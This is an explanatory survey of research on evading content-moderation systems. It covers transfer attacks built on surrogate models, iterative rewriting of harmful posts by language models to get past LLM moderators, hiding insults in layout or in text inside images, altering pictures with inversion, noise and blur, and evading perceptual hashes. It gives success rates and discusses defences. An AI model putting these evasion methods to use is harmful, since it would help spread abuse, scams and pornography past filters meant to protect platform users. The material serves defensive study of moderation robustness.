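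*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) studies how such differences affect transfer. DUMB loosely stands for three properties of the surrogate and target: the source of the training data, the model's architecture (its internal design), and the balance between classes in the training data. Each can match or differ between the two models, which gives eight cases.

The researchers chose three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they built one dataset from Google's image search and another from Bing's. They trained 72 models, using three architectures on each dataset and making the smaller class 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the examples. They then used every model as a surrogate against every other model for the same task. They ran almost 13,000 tests, using seven calculated attacks and six simple alterations such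 as blur, all on pictures the models had classified correctly before the changes.

Architecture mattered most. The calculated attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target shared one, and were often nearly useless otherwise. Alecci and colleagues chart the losses case by case but give no overall figure.

Training data also affected the results, though less consistently. For classifiers that distinguish men from women, attacks developed on models trained with Bing pictures worked better against those trained with Google pictures than the reverse. For classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs, the direction made little difference.

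When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, disguising a member of that class as the common one was easy, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but the reverse was very hard. If prohibited posts are the rare class in a moderation classifier's training data, hiding a violation should be easier than getting innocent content flagged.

Transfer also depended on the task. Attacks transferred poorly between the models for classifying bicycles and motorbikes, which were almost perfectly accurate, and well between the less accurate models for classifying men and women. The link between accuracy and resistance is tentative because it rests on only three tasks. If it holds, moderation models may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks, since categories such as hate speech are much harder to define than motorbikes, and so harder to classify accurately.

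Simple alterations worked better than calculated attacks in roughly a quarter of the comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. Alecci and colleagues later built on that finding in *Old Tricks, New Models*, which tested commercial services using simple alterations and no surrogate.

More recently, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested three attacks on five detectors of deepfakes (AI-altered images of faces). On average, the attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time when the surrogate matched the target and 68.7% when its architecture differed. The strongest attack's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 89.8%, so a different architecture protects the operator less reliably than the earlier DUMB results suggest.

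The average success rate fell to between 53% and 56% on pictures from a collection that neither the surrogate nor the target had trained on. Those figures are harder to interpret because the detectors were already less accurate on that collection, and Serrano and colleagues count every attacked picture that the detector misclassified as a success, including any that it would have got wrong without an attack.

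Transfer to commercial systems can be harder still. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service was much harder to fool than the models researchers usually study. However, that attack tried to make the service return a particular wrong label, and a spammer only needs to avoid one label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers on transfer and found no standard way of testing it, which may have biased published comparisons.

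Building a surrogate takes data, computing power and skill, so researchers are the clearest examples of people who do it. A reseller could spread the cost over many customers. The 2018 advertisers used noise, blur and stickers, which required no surrogate, and attackers have little reason to train one when these simpler methods work.

### Open weights and insiders

Some moderation models can be downloaded along with their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An attacker who finds out that a platform uses one can run a private copy and test as many alterations as they like without being flagged or banned. This is white-box access, and it makes results on the private copy a much better guide to how the platform's model will behave than results on a surrogate. It also helps attackers who want a guard model (one that screens text for another system) to flag innocent content.

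This access is open to anyone with some technical skill who knows which model the platform uses. The DUMB study points out that an attacker's surrogate can also match the target by accident, because both sides chose the standard dataset and the leading architecture.

Even a perfect copy of the model leaves out the rest of the system, including the threshold for removal, the account's history and the rules for sending a post to a human. Insiders such as employees, contractors and former staff may know all of these. They may also know about exceptions that testing from an ordinary account wouldn't uncover. Facebook, for example, secretly exempted high-profile accounts from routine moderation under a programme called XCheck. Insiders' knowledge goes out of date as the operator changes its models and rules, but current staff can keep up.

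### What can operators keep secret?

Operators can limit how often an account posts, make new accounts harder to create, and hide the classifier's scores. These measures do little against transfer attacks, which may need only one attempt (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*).

One study used nine attacks and 181 image models to test whether an operator should also hide the fact that it has hardened its model, meaning trained it to resist attacks. Attacks worked better when the surrogate, the attacker's stand-in for the target, was hardened like the target or ordinary like the target. On one standard dataset, an ordinary surrogate reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49 percentage points more than the best hardened surrogate did. Against hardened targets, hardened surrogates did better, but by only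 about five points.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that secrecy can help the defender. But on these averages, an attacker who has to guess can use an ordinary surrogate and lose little if the guess is wrong. Keeping the secret therefore helps an operator with a hardened model by only a few points, although the difference was larger for some attacks.

The most disputed kind of secrecy is silent suppression, often called shadow banning, in which a platform reduces the reach of a post or account without telling the user. It is attractive for security because attackers can't learn from a verdict they never see. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) explains why this secrecy works better for demotions than for removals. Users soon notice a hidden removal because all views and comments stop, and they can check by logging out or asking a friend. A demotion is much harder to detect because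 the reach of posts goes up and down anyway.

Researchers have detected demotions by using automated accounts or volunteers to collect rankings on a large scale. Most users cannot do this, but a spammer with hundreds of accounts already has much of the necessary infrastructure and can also track sales. An honest creator may therefore take longer than a well-equipped spammer to notice silent suppression.

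Leerssen also doubts that platforms need as much secrecy as they say, because secrecy protects them from bad publicity as well as from spam. After YouTube began telling creators in 2018 which of their videos could not earn advertising money, many complained of inconsistency and discrimination. They could not have made those complaints without knowing which videos were affected.

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, stops payments for it, or suspends their account. The statement must include the measure taken, the rule applied, the facts behind the decision, the role of automation and the ways to appeal. Platforms also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission, as *Trading nuance for scale* describes.

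The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform can silently suppress a large counterfeit-shoe operation. Leerssen considers the exception narrow. Merely annoying spam and political influence campaigns do not qualify. An earlier EU law on business users instead allows secrecy towards those who have repeatedly broken the rules, which a platform can judge more easily than whether each post is deceptive. The duty also applies only if the platform knows the user's electronic contact details, according to the text of Article 17 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

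A statement of reasons gives an attacker a clear verdict in place of an uncertain signal. How much more it reveals depends on how specific it has to be. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint against Facebook by the German civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argues that the reasons must be as detailed as reasonably possible and make clear which aspect of the content is at issue. Honest users need that detail to appeal, but attackers can also use it to see which part to change. The statement does not have to include a confidence score, however, so a platform can explain its decision without giving attackers the number that makes a search like TREPAT's efficient.

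Appeals are also becoming easier. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the company has four months to simplify how users in the EU report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Ströbele Romero objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) that this leaves other problems unsolved, including unjustified account bans. Closing accounts after fewer violations would make attacks harder, but it would also lead to more unjustified bans.

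## How well does text moderation hold up against rewriting?

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that small spelling changes could defeat Perspective, a service for scoring the "toxicity" of comments that Google and its Jigsaw unit had recently launched. They took nine insulting sentences from the service's demonstration page and misspelled the offensive words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The original sentences scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%, though the insults were still readable. An alteration that worked for a word in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. However, nine hand-picked sentences don't give a success rate, and the researchers could see a score after every attempt.

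Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a broader test on seven hate-speech classifiers by changing words, moving the spaces between words, or adding unrelated harmless words. Every classifier was vulnerable to some degree. Combining two methods completely defeated the word-based classifiers and badly weakened the character-based ones. It also weakened Perspective.

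Perspective's model has changed since then, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious gaps after a 2022 update. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. For operators, tests of the language models that now do much of the moderation matter more than tests of Perspective.

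### Why readers understand what classifiers miss

Before a language model processes a post, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Tokens are usually common words or fragments of rarer ones. "Casino" may be a single token that appeared thousands of times in the training data, often near text about betting. An extra letter splits it into fragments that rarely appeared together. Readers barely notice the change because the shape of the word and the rest of the sentence make the meaning obvious.

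Some older classifiers replace every word they don't recognise with the same placeholder. Gröndahl and colleagues found that one of their classifiers had learned to associate this placeholder with harmless text, so misspelling a slur could make a post look less harmful to it. Classifiers that use short strings of characters are harder to fool this way. For example, "casino" contains the three-character strings "cas", "asi", "sin" and "ino", and doubling the "i" changes only "sin".

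Adding harmless words exploits a different weakness. If a classifier combines evidence from the whole post, a friendly word such as "love" can offset a hostile one, even when a reader can see that the friendly word is unrelated to the insult.

Coded words like "unalive", known as "algospeak", are even harder to handle. A code can also be an ordinary, correctly spelled word with a special meaning in one community, which a spell checker cannot detect. Chinese allows many more codes because many characters sound alike and some can be split into parts that are themselves characters. But advertisers need codes that strangers can guess, and those are also easier for the operator's staff to learn.

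Layout can also carry meaning. A reader notices bold type, colour, or words lined up down the page, but a text classifier often receives only the characters in sequence.

### Rewriting after each rejection

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps revising. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, collected 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All had escaped moderation until users reported them, and all showed signs of deliberate disguise. Five moderation specialists recorded what the posts meant and how their writers had disguised them.

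The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion", which means luring users to contacts or services elsewhere. Software grouped them into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises. For each cluster, the test repeats four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every post according to a written strategy for the cluster.
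2. The moderation model under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the original harmful meaning still is.
4. Another model works out whether the rewrites were too blatant or too obscure and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it improves the cluster's overall score.

A rewrite counts as a success if it passes moderation and scores at least 0.5 for readability. For example, if 16 of 20 rewrites pass moderation but three of those score below 0.5 for readability, the success rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

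After twelve rounds of rewriting, the average success rate against seven leading language models was 80.3%, but the models had already missed 38.4% of the posts before rewriting. The last column below estimates the effect on posts that each model originally caught, which is closer to the usual attack success rate.

| Moderation model | Missed before rewriting | Success after 12 rounds | Minimum success on posts first caught |
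|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 76% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 80% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 68% |

The estimate assumes that every post the model missed at first still counted as a success after rewriting. On average, rewriting then succeeded for 41.9 of the 61.6 posts per 100 that the model had caught, or 68%. If some of the posts missed at first failed after rewriting, the true rate for the caught posts was higher.

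Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud. This may be because an insult has to stay hostile to work, while a gambling advertisement needs only a hint and a way to make contact. Average success exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters, so a single strategy often worked for a whole cluster of posts. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

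### How far does the 80% figure carry over?

The success rate depends on a language model's readability ratings, which Jian and colleagues compared with human judgement on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. The model used in this comparison rated 272 of them readable, and people agreed on 228 (84%). People also recognised the harm in 128 (77%) of the 166 it rated unreadable, so the researchers describe their success rate as a conservative lower bound.

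That conclusion doesn't quite follow. If 16% of the counted successes are unreadable, 80.3% falls to about 67%. Overlooked successes could raise the figure again, but only if enough of the remaining rewrites passed moderation. If all of them did, it would be about 82%. The comparison model also receives the original post, which shows what meaning to look for, while an ordinary reader has only the rewrite.

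The attacker's choice of rewriting model makes an even bigger difference. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which seldom refuses such requests, had a 73.0% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the rate fell to 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. With GPT-5.5 it was only 12.3%, mostly because the model refused, removed the harmful meaning or added warnings. An attacker can choose a more compliant model, but access to just any language model is not enough.

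The attacks also transferred between moderation models but were much less effective. Rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 49% to 55% of the time against the other two. These models had already missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, so the transferred rewrites added 14 to 21 percentage points. Rewriting directly against each model added 36 to 41 points, so rewrites developed against a different model kept roughly two-fifths to half of the benefit.

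The test also gave the attacker a reason with every verdict and, like the TREPAT study, did not penalize failed attempts. With about 22 posts per cluster, twelve rounds require about 260 submissions. A seller who reused a successful strategy could spread the loss of accounts over many posts, but the researchers scored each strategy on the same posts they had used to improve it, so it might succeed less often on new posts of the same kind.

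A language model with a prompt is also not a whole moderation system. The prompt for traffic diversion, for example, instructs the model to pass a post when the evidence is insufficient, to avoid annoying honest users. This leniency may have raised the figures both before and after rewriting, but it cannot alone explain the increase, because the prompts stayed the same. A stricter prompt might catch more, but it might also flag harmless posts, which the benchmark cannot measure because it contains none.

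A platform can also check where a link leads, what else an account has posted and whether users complain. Users had reported all 5,002 original posts. This is an encouraging sign for user reports, but it also means the collection leaves out disguised posts that readers welcomed and so did not report.

### Hiding a message in the layout

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with only ordinary accounts and a few attempts. They left the harmful words readable but scattered them through friendly reviews of hotels, films and other products, using spacing and emphasis to make them stand out. Someone looking at the page could pick out the hostile message, but a classifier received it mixed in with praise.

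The researchers first tested which layouts people could read. In one round, 120 participants compared 108 combinations of arrangement and formatting. In a second, 250 participants looked for harmful content in the 21 best combinations and typed out what they found. The researchers checked these answers by hand, because some people claimed to have recognised the message but had copied words from the review. They kept ten combinations that at least 80% of participants could read. For the best combination, the figure was 92%.

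They then tested thirteen commercial services and downloadable guard models. Before the attack, Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, caught 75% to 98% of the harmful sentences, depending on the category. After a single attempt using the most readable layout, it caught none. Microsoft's Azure service did best in this test, catching only 12% to 17%. With up to three attempts, detection fell below 1% across the systems, while human recognition stayed above 86%.

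The researchers separately tested four older toxicity classifiers, which did slightly better, still catching 12% to 16% after three attempts. But these classifiers were weaker at detection to begin with, catching only 60% to 69% of the undisguised sentences.

Mixing harmful words into a friendly review got past Perspective about 70% of the time without visual cues and 99% of the time with them. Highlighting that never reaches a classifier cannot change its score, so some of the extra success must come from other differences in the text, such as formatting codes or word order. Visual cues may mainly help readers find a message that the friendly text would otherwise hide.

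Recognition would probably be lower in ordinary use, because participants knew they were looking for harmful language and people scrolling through reviews usually aren't looking for it. In control surveys with only harmless text, participants reported harm about 3% of the time, so they were not simply guessing. A victim who already expects abuse may spot a hidden insult at once, but a potential customer may scroll past a hidden advertisement.

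The attack also depends on what the platform displays. Yang and colleagues surveyed the formatting available on five platforms, including Reddit, X and YouTube, and found that some layouts would work only on certain sites. Without highlighting, their best result was still complete evasion with 84% recognition. However, they tested moderation systems through APIs and posted nothing on a live platform, where any reader who recognises the message can also report it.

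### A filter in daily use

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) directly tested a deployed filter in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. The filter, AutoMod, screens viewers' chat messages on the live-streaming service Twitch, and each streamer chooses how strict it is. The researchers set up private channels and sent more than 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless text.

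At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. In two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation more than slurs, it caught 6% to 7%. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 slur-free messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them.

This dependence on particular words makes deliberate evasion easy. The researchers chose 50 sensitive words and phrases, all of which AutoMod blocked in their original form, and disguised them in six ways. With the most effective method, AutoMod caught only 4% of them. It did much better on a few very common slurs, catching all but one kind of disguise, so Twitch seems to have put more work into the worst words.

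AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages that had not been rewritten, so many users would not need to rewrite theirs. A perfect evasion method could get at most the other 22% through. Improving AutoMod's ordinary detection would do more good than defending it against rewriting.

Because AutoMod relies on words, it also blocks innocent speech. The researchers asked a language model to use 20 sensitive phrases in educational or supportive statements. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these statements at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a more moderate one. Adding more words to the filter would catch some hateful messages, but it would probably block more innocent ones too.

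Seven language models given Twitch's guidelines as instructions caught between 72% and 86% of unaltered hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. Live chat needs very fast decisions, which may partly explain why Twitch used a simpler system. The audit took place between December 2024 and January 2025, so AutoMod may have changed since. It covered only English, so the results may not apply to other languages.

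### Changing the verdict on an account

Rewriting a post may not hide the account behind it, because operators can also classify accounts by their posting history. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) attacks this kind of classifier by adding one new post to an account's history. The existing posts stay unchanged, so the attacker does not have to disguise any harmful ones.

The researchers trained a text generator to write a post that changes the classifier's output and matches the user's style, recent interests and current topic. They tested it on 3,940 Yelp reviewers and 794 Wikipedia editors, roughly half of whom were fake reviewers or vandals. One of the two classifiers they attacked was based on TIES, a model Facebook used to find malicious accounts.

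The added post reversed between 21% and 36% of previously correct verdicts when the attacker had full access to the classifier, and between 20% and 33% when the attacker had only a surrogate to practise on. These figures include honest users newly labelled malicious, so they are not the share of malicious accounts that escaped detection.

Much of the effect required no sophisticated attack. Repeating one of the user's old posts reversed between 8% and 22% of correct verdicts. On the Wikipedia data, this worked 21.3% of the time against one classifier, compared with 27.0% for the generated post. A classifier that changes its verdict this often after a harmless repetition is unstable even without an attack.

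The classifiers were also weak before the attack. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious users found with the share of flagged users who were actually malicious, ranged from 0.60 to 0.69. If the researchers calculated these for the malicious group, as is common, labelling everyone malicious would have scored about 0.66. He and colleagues also used only the part of TIES that examines a sequence of posts, because their data lacked the connections between accounts that Facebook's full model uses. Although the study is good evidence that one post can sway such a classifier, it does little to establish how often this would work on Facebook.

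### Which defences have worked?

The original misspelling attacks are now much less effective. Yang and colleagues tried three older methods of altering characters or words, and GPT-4o missed only 8% to 10% of the altered sentences, including any it would have missed unaltered. Perspective missed about 32%, but it had already missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the category. Hosseini and colleagues had suggested spell checking as a defence but warned that it could cause more false alarms. Larger language models seem to have reduced the problem without a separate spelling filter, though they remain vulnerable to attacks that use codes or layout.

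Training on more moderation data has helped little. Jian and colleagues trained three small language models on 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful, and repeated the twelve-round attack. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% against Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The only large improvement was on pornography with Qwen3-4B, where the success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%.

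These models trained on a fixed set of posts that did not include the rewrites that later defeated them. Training on such rewrites, known as adversarial training, might work better, but Gröndahl and colleagues found that it did not fully protect against even simple changes to words and spacing. Each new kind of rewrite also requires new training examples, which operators usually get only after some posts have evaded moderation.

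For attacks that use layout, Yang and colleagues recommend building the relevant transformations into the model. They found that changing the prompt did not generalise well, but they give no detection rates for their preferred solution. Removing colour and other formatting before classification would not be enough, because capital letters could still guide readers to the message, which they recognised about 80% of the time. A platform could instead have a second model examine an image of the displayed post. This would address the mismatch between what the classifier reads and what users see, but the platform would have to process an extra image for every post it checks.

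Explicit rules can correct one mistake but may create another. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, found that Perspective still gave high toxicity scores to negated insults, a weakness known since 2017. Their software looks for "not" and reverses the score of the phrase it affects, so "not an idiot" goes from 0.93 to 0.07. This is fairer to someone defending another user. But most readers would still take "I'm not saying you're an idiot" as an insult, and an attacker who knew the rule could use such phrasing to get a lower score. The method also does not try to handle sarcasm.

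Georgia Tech's *Research Finds Models Used to Detect Malicious Users on Popular Social Sites* reported in 2021 that the PETGEN team was developing a defence for classifiers that judge whole accounts. The Twitch audit incidentally offers some evidence for another approach, monitoring how accounts behave. Shukla and colleagues stayed within Twitch's limits on message frequency, but the platform repeatedly banned their automated accounts, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the work. They suspect Twitch's anti-fraud measures were responsible. If so, Twitch kept catching the accounts even though its chat filter missed most of their hateful messages, and rewording the messages might not have helped.

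## How well does image moderation hold up against altered pictures?

A type of alteration that gets a new picture past a classifier may not stop perceptual hashing from recognising a copy of a known picture, because the two methods reach their decisions differently.

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and processes it in layers. The early layers detect simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes such as a body or a weapon. The model then scores each category. An attacker can therefore try to disrupt the edges or colours that the model relies on while keeping the picture recognisable to people.

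Perceptual hashing compares pictures without judging what they show. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software standardises a picture (for instance, by smoothing it), extracts a small set of overall features, and rounds these into a string of ones and zeros. Two pictures match if the share of differing bits is below a threshold. For a 256-bit hash, a threshold of 0.1 allows up to 25 bits to differ, and a threshold of 0.3 allows up to 76.

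### Seven simple alterations

Alecci and colleagues tested image classifiers from OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries in all. OpenAI built its service on GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and pictures. The service is free, so small platforms may rely on it as their main filter.

Three of the seven alterations are fixed: removing the colour, inverting the colours as in a photographic negative, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four add blur or noise in adjustable amounts.

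Each service checked the same random sample of 1,000 pornographic pictures. Before any alteration, OpenAI flagged 912, Amazon 962 and Google 985. The table gives the share of these flagged pictures that passed after each alteration.

| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours inverted | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Colour removed | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
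| Black and white specks, with similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

Inversion got 423 of the 962 pictures past Amazon. The researchers counted a picture as flagged if Amazon returned any warning label, so those 423 had lost every label. For Google, they counted only the top two of its five likelihood levels as flagged. A platform that sets its thresholds differently would get different rates.

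A negative is a poor way to attract people to an advertisement, but inverting it again restores the original picture. An operator could probably remove most of this weakness by also checking an inverted copy of each upload, though each upload would then need two checks.

For blur and noise, the results depend on how similar the altered picture must stay to the original. Alecci and colleagues measured similarity with a score that is 1 for identical pictures. For each picture, they used the strongest tested setting that kept the score at or above a chosen limit. With the limit at 0.6, adding specks of noise got 30.4% of the flagged pictures past OpenAI's moderation. With no limit, 99.6% of the same pictures passed at some tested strength.

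An attacker could also do slightly better than 30.4% within the limit, because the test tried only the strongest permitted setting, and a picture that fails there may pass at a weaker one. However, a similarity formula cannot show that people still recognise the content, and Alecci and colleagues did not test this with viewers.

### Which kinds of harm are easiest to disguise?

The results by type of harm cover only OpenAI's service. Alecci and colleagues took 3,010 pictures from a collection covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the service initially flagged 704 of them. Averaged over all the alterations, self-harm was the easiest category to get past the service, followed by sexual content. Violence was the hardest at most of the similarity limits. The ranking comes from a chart that doesn't give exact percentages.

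Inversion succeeded on 34.7% of the 704 flagged pictures, compared with 8.1% of the purely pornographic sample. This may be because explicit pornography scores far above the threshold, whereas a picture that hints at self-harm may be borderline before anyone alters it.

The researchers also tested 11,605 memes from a research collection on hateful content. OpenAI's service flagged 1,337, and inversion got 21.5% of those through. But the service's hate and harassment categories apply only to text, so it presumably flagged these memes for sex, violence or self-harm. The result is therefore weak evidence about hateful memes, many of which may pass unaltered.

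### The pictures that advertisers posted

Laboratory research has focused on adversarial examples, pictures with small, calculated changes that people can hardly see. Advertisers in China's pornography trade used much cruder methods in 2018. Yuan and colleagues found noise in 49% of the 4,353 pictures they collected, stickers or other objects covering part of the picture in 35%, rotation in 25% and blur in 19%. Only 3.7% had altered colours. Just under a fifth of the pictures combined at least three kinds of distortion.

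The altered pictures could still work as advertisements because the content stayed recognisable and no viewer compared them with an original. Advertisers also disguised the contact details. A common open-source scanner could not read 42% of the QR codes, but WeChat's scanner could.

Each of the four detectors in the study caught between 29% and 40% of the pictures, and 35.6% of the pictures escaped all four. The collection leaves out pictures that all four caught, so a separate test is a better guide to how well detectors handle altered pictures. Yuan and colleagues distorted 250 ordinary pornographic pictures in five ways and at several settings, which made detectors from Google and Yahoo less reliable. Light noise had a strong effect and heavier noise added little, while blur had more effect as it became stronger.

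The distortions interfere with the edges that a classifier detects, because noise adds false edges and blur weakens real ones. Yuan and colleagues examined the first layer of Yahoo's model and found that the distortions had badly degraded the features it extracted.

The researchers also searched the collection for adversarial examples and found none. To check that their software wasn't missing them, they made 200 of their own, and the software caught 196. Invisible changes are more useful to someone who wants to pass off an altered picture as untouched.

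### Calculated changes and the UGUARD defence

Changes calculated using one model can also work against commercial services. In *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate model to alter 50 sexually explicit pictures, then submitted them to five widely available detectors. On average, the detectors caught 88% of the original pictures but only 44% of those altered with the most effective method. The detection rate fell from 84% to 6% for Yahoo's open-source model, but only from 90% to 76% for Google's service. A sample of 50 pictures is too small to separate services that differ by only a few percentage points.

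The researchers' defence, UGUARD, separates a picture's fine detail from its broad areas of light and colour. They expected most of the calculated changes to be in the fine detail, so UGUARD replaces it with an approximation built from patterns in clean pictures. A classifier trained partly on attacked pictures then checks the result. If it detects something unsafe, UGUARD covers that part and checks again.

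In tests with sexual, bullying and self-harm pictures, UGUARD was between 84% and 95% accurate under attack, including attacks it had not been trained on. An ordinary classifier was between 0% and 5% accurate under the strongest attack. On unaltered pictures, UGUARD was three to four percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier for sexual and self-harm content, but more accurate for bullying.

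Bethany and colleagues claimed only that UGUARD protects against known attacks, and they left weaknesses in its rebuilding step for later work. An attacker who knew how UGUARD worked could try changing the broad areas that it keeps. They also reported that UGUARD covered the unsafe parts of 91% of 1,020 pictures found online. However, they had selected pictures that it already detected, and they gave no evidence that anyone had altered them to evade a classifier.

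### Can moderators read text inside pictures?

In 2022, an insult typed into a picture could often get past an image classifier. In *Captcha Attack*, Conti, Pajola and Tricomi (2022) put 502 offensive words and phrases on plain white backgrounds. Amazon's and Microsoft's image services passed all of them, and Google's passed 96%. These services checked for content such as nudity and violence but did not analyze the words.

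The researchers then added software that extracts text from pictures and sent the results to a text classifier. This caught nearly all the plain versions. They also tried text distorted like a captcha, the puzzle websites use to tell people from software. Two styles of distortion evaded the combined system almost every time, and a milder one evaded it about 80% of the time.

Conti and colleagues also trained models to recognise captchas so that a platform could block them or send them to a human. The models were almost perfect on styles they had trained on, but caught nothing in 29 of 36 tests on new styles.

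Multimodal models can read text in pictures without separate software, but they miss much of the text that someone has disguised. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, collected or generated 1,700 pictures containing harmful text that at least two of three human checkers could read. Some of the text was tiny, faint, handwritten or formed by the shapes in a landscape. Other text was easier to read but looked like part of a receipt or sat within a long harmless passage.

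OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 98.6% of the pictures as safe, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5%. Four versions of Qwen3-VL, a model anyone can download, passed between 88% and 92%, and the largest did little better than the smallest.

The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they did not detect the text. GPT-5 extracted it from only 0.3% of the pictures that hid words in AI-generated scenery. In other cases they extracted the text but did not classify it as harmful. When the disguise was in the context, Gemini extracted the text from 64% of the pictures and still passed 84% of them. Better text extraction solved the plain-text problem in 2022, but it would not fix this second failure.

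The test did not include the same messages in plain type, so the disguises may account for only some of the harmful text that the models missed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may read better. Even so, an operator cannot assume that a multimodal moderator has read and understood every word that a person can.

Li and colleagues tried two defences. Instructing the largest Qwen3-VL model to examine each picture step by step reduced the share missed from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised false alarms on harmless pictures from 1.5% to 4.2%. Training a smaller Qwen model on half of the collection cut the share missed in the other half much further, from 95.0% to 13.5%, but raised false alarms from 1.6% to 8.2%. On a platform with a million harmless pictures, that would mean 82,000 false alarms instead of 16,000.

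The trained model extracted the text from only 35% of the pictures, up from 25%. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned to recognise what disguises look like. The training and test pictures used the same nine kinds of disguise, so the model may do much worse on a new kind, as the captcha detector did.

### Matching known pictures

A match threshold has to be higher than the difference ordinary edits make and lower than the usual difference between unrelated pictures. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found many ordinary edits change fewer than 10% of the bits in a hash, while most pairs of different pictures differ in more than 30%. Hao and colleagues found that security researchers have mostly used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4.

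That seems to leave a comfortable gap, but "most pairs" is not good enough for a large platform, which compares every upload with every stored hash:

**False matches = uploads × stored hashes × false-match rate per comparison**

Suppose a platform receives 100 million pictures a day and compares each with one million stored hashes. If one comparison in a billion produces a false match, the platform will get 100,000 false matches a day. If a looser threshold raises the rate to one in 100 million, it will get a million. An operator therefore cannot loosen the threshold enough to catch every altered copy.

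An attacker tries to push a copy's hash past the matching threshold without changing the picture much. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022) reported that an attacker without access to a system's internals could alter more than 99.9% of pictures to avoid a match while preserving their content. They concluded that these results raised "serious doubts" about proposals to use hashing on people's devices before messages are encrypted.

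Madden and colleagues argue that such findings exaggerate the danger because the tests give the attacker too much freedom. They limited the visible distortion, allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed more than 30% of the hash's bits. In tests with 100 pictures, the highest success rates against three widely used hashing systems were 1%, 28% and 92%.

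The paper describes all three systems as notably robust, which fits the first result but hardly the third. The 1% figure also depends on the limits. An earlier attack on the same system reached 73%, but used up to eight million queries per picture. An operator with a threshold tighter than 0.3 would be easier to evade, because fewer bits would have to change.

Ordinary users never see a platform's hashes, so even 5,000 queries may be unrealistic. But an attacker may not need those queries. Hao and colleagues altered pictures to fool a hashing system on their own computer, then tried them on image search engines. The relevant results disappeared from the first page for every picture tested on TinEye and Microsoft's Bing, and for 64% on Google. Search engines rank results differently from a moderation database, so these rates do not carry over directly.

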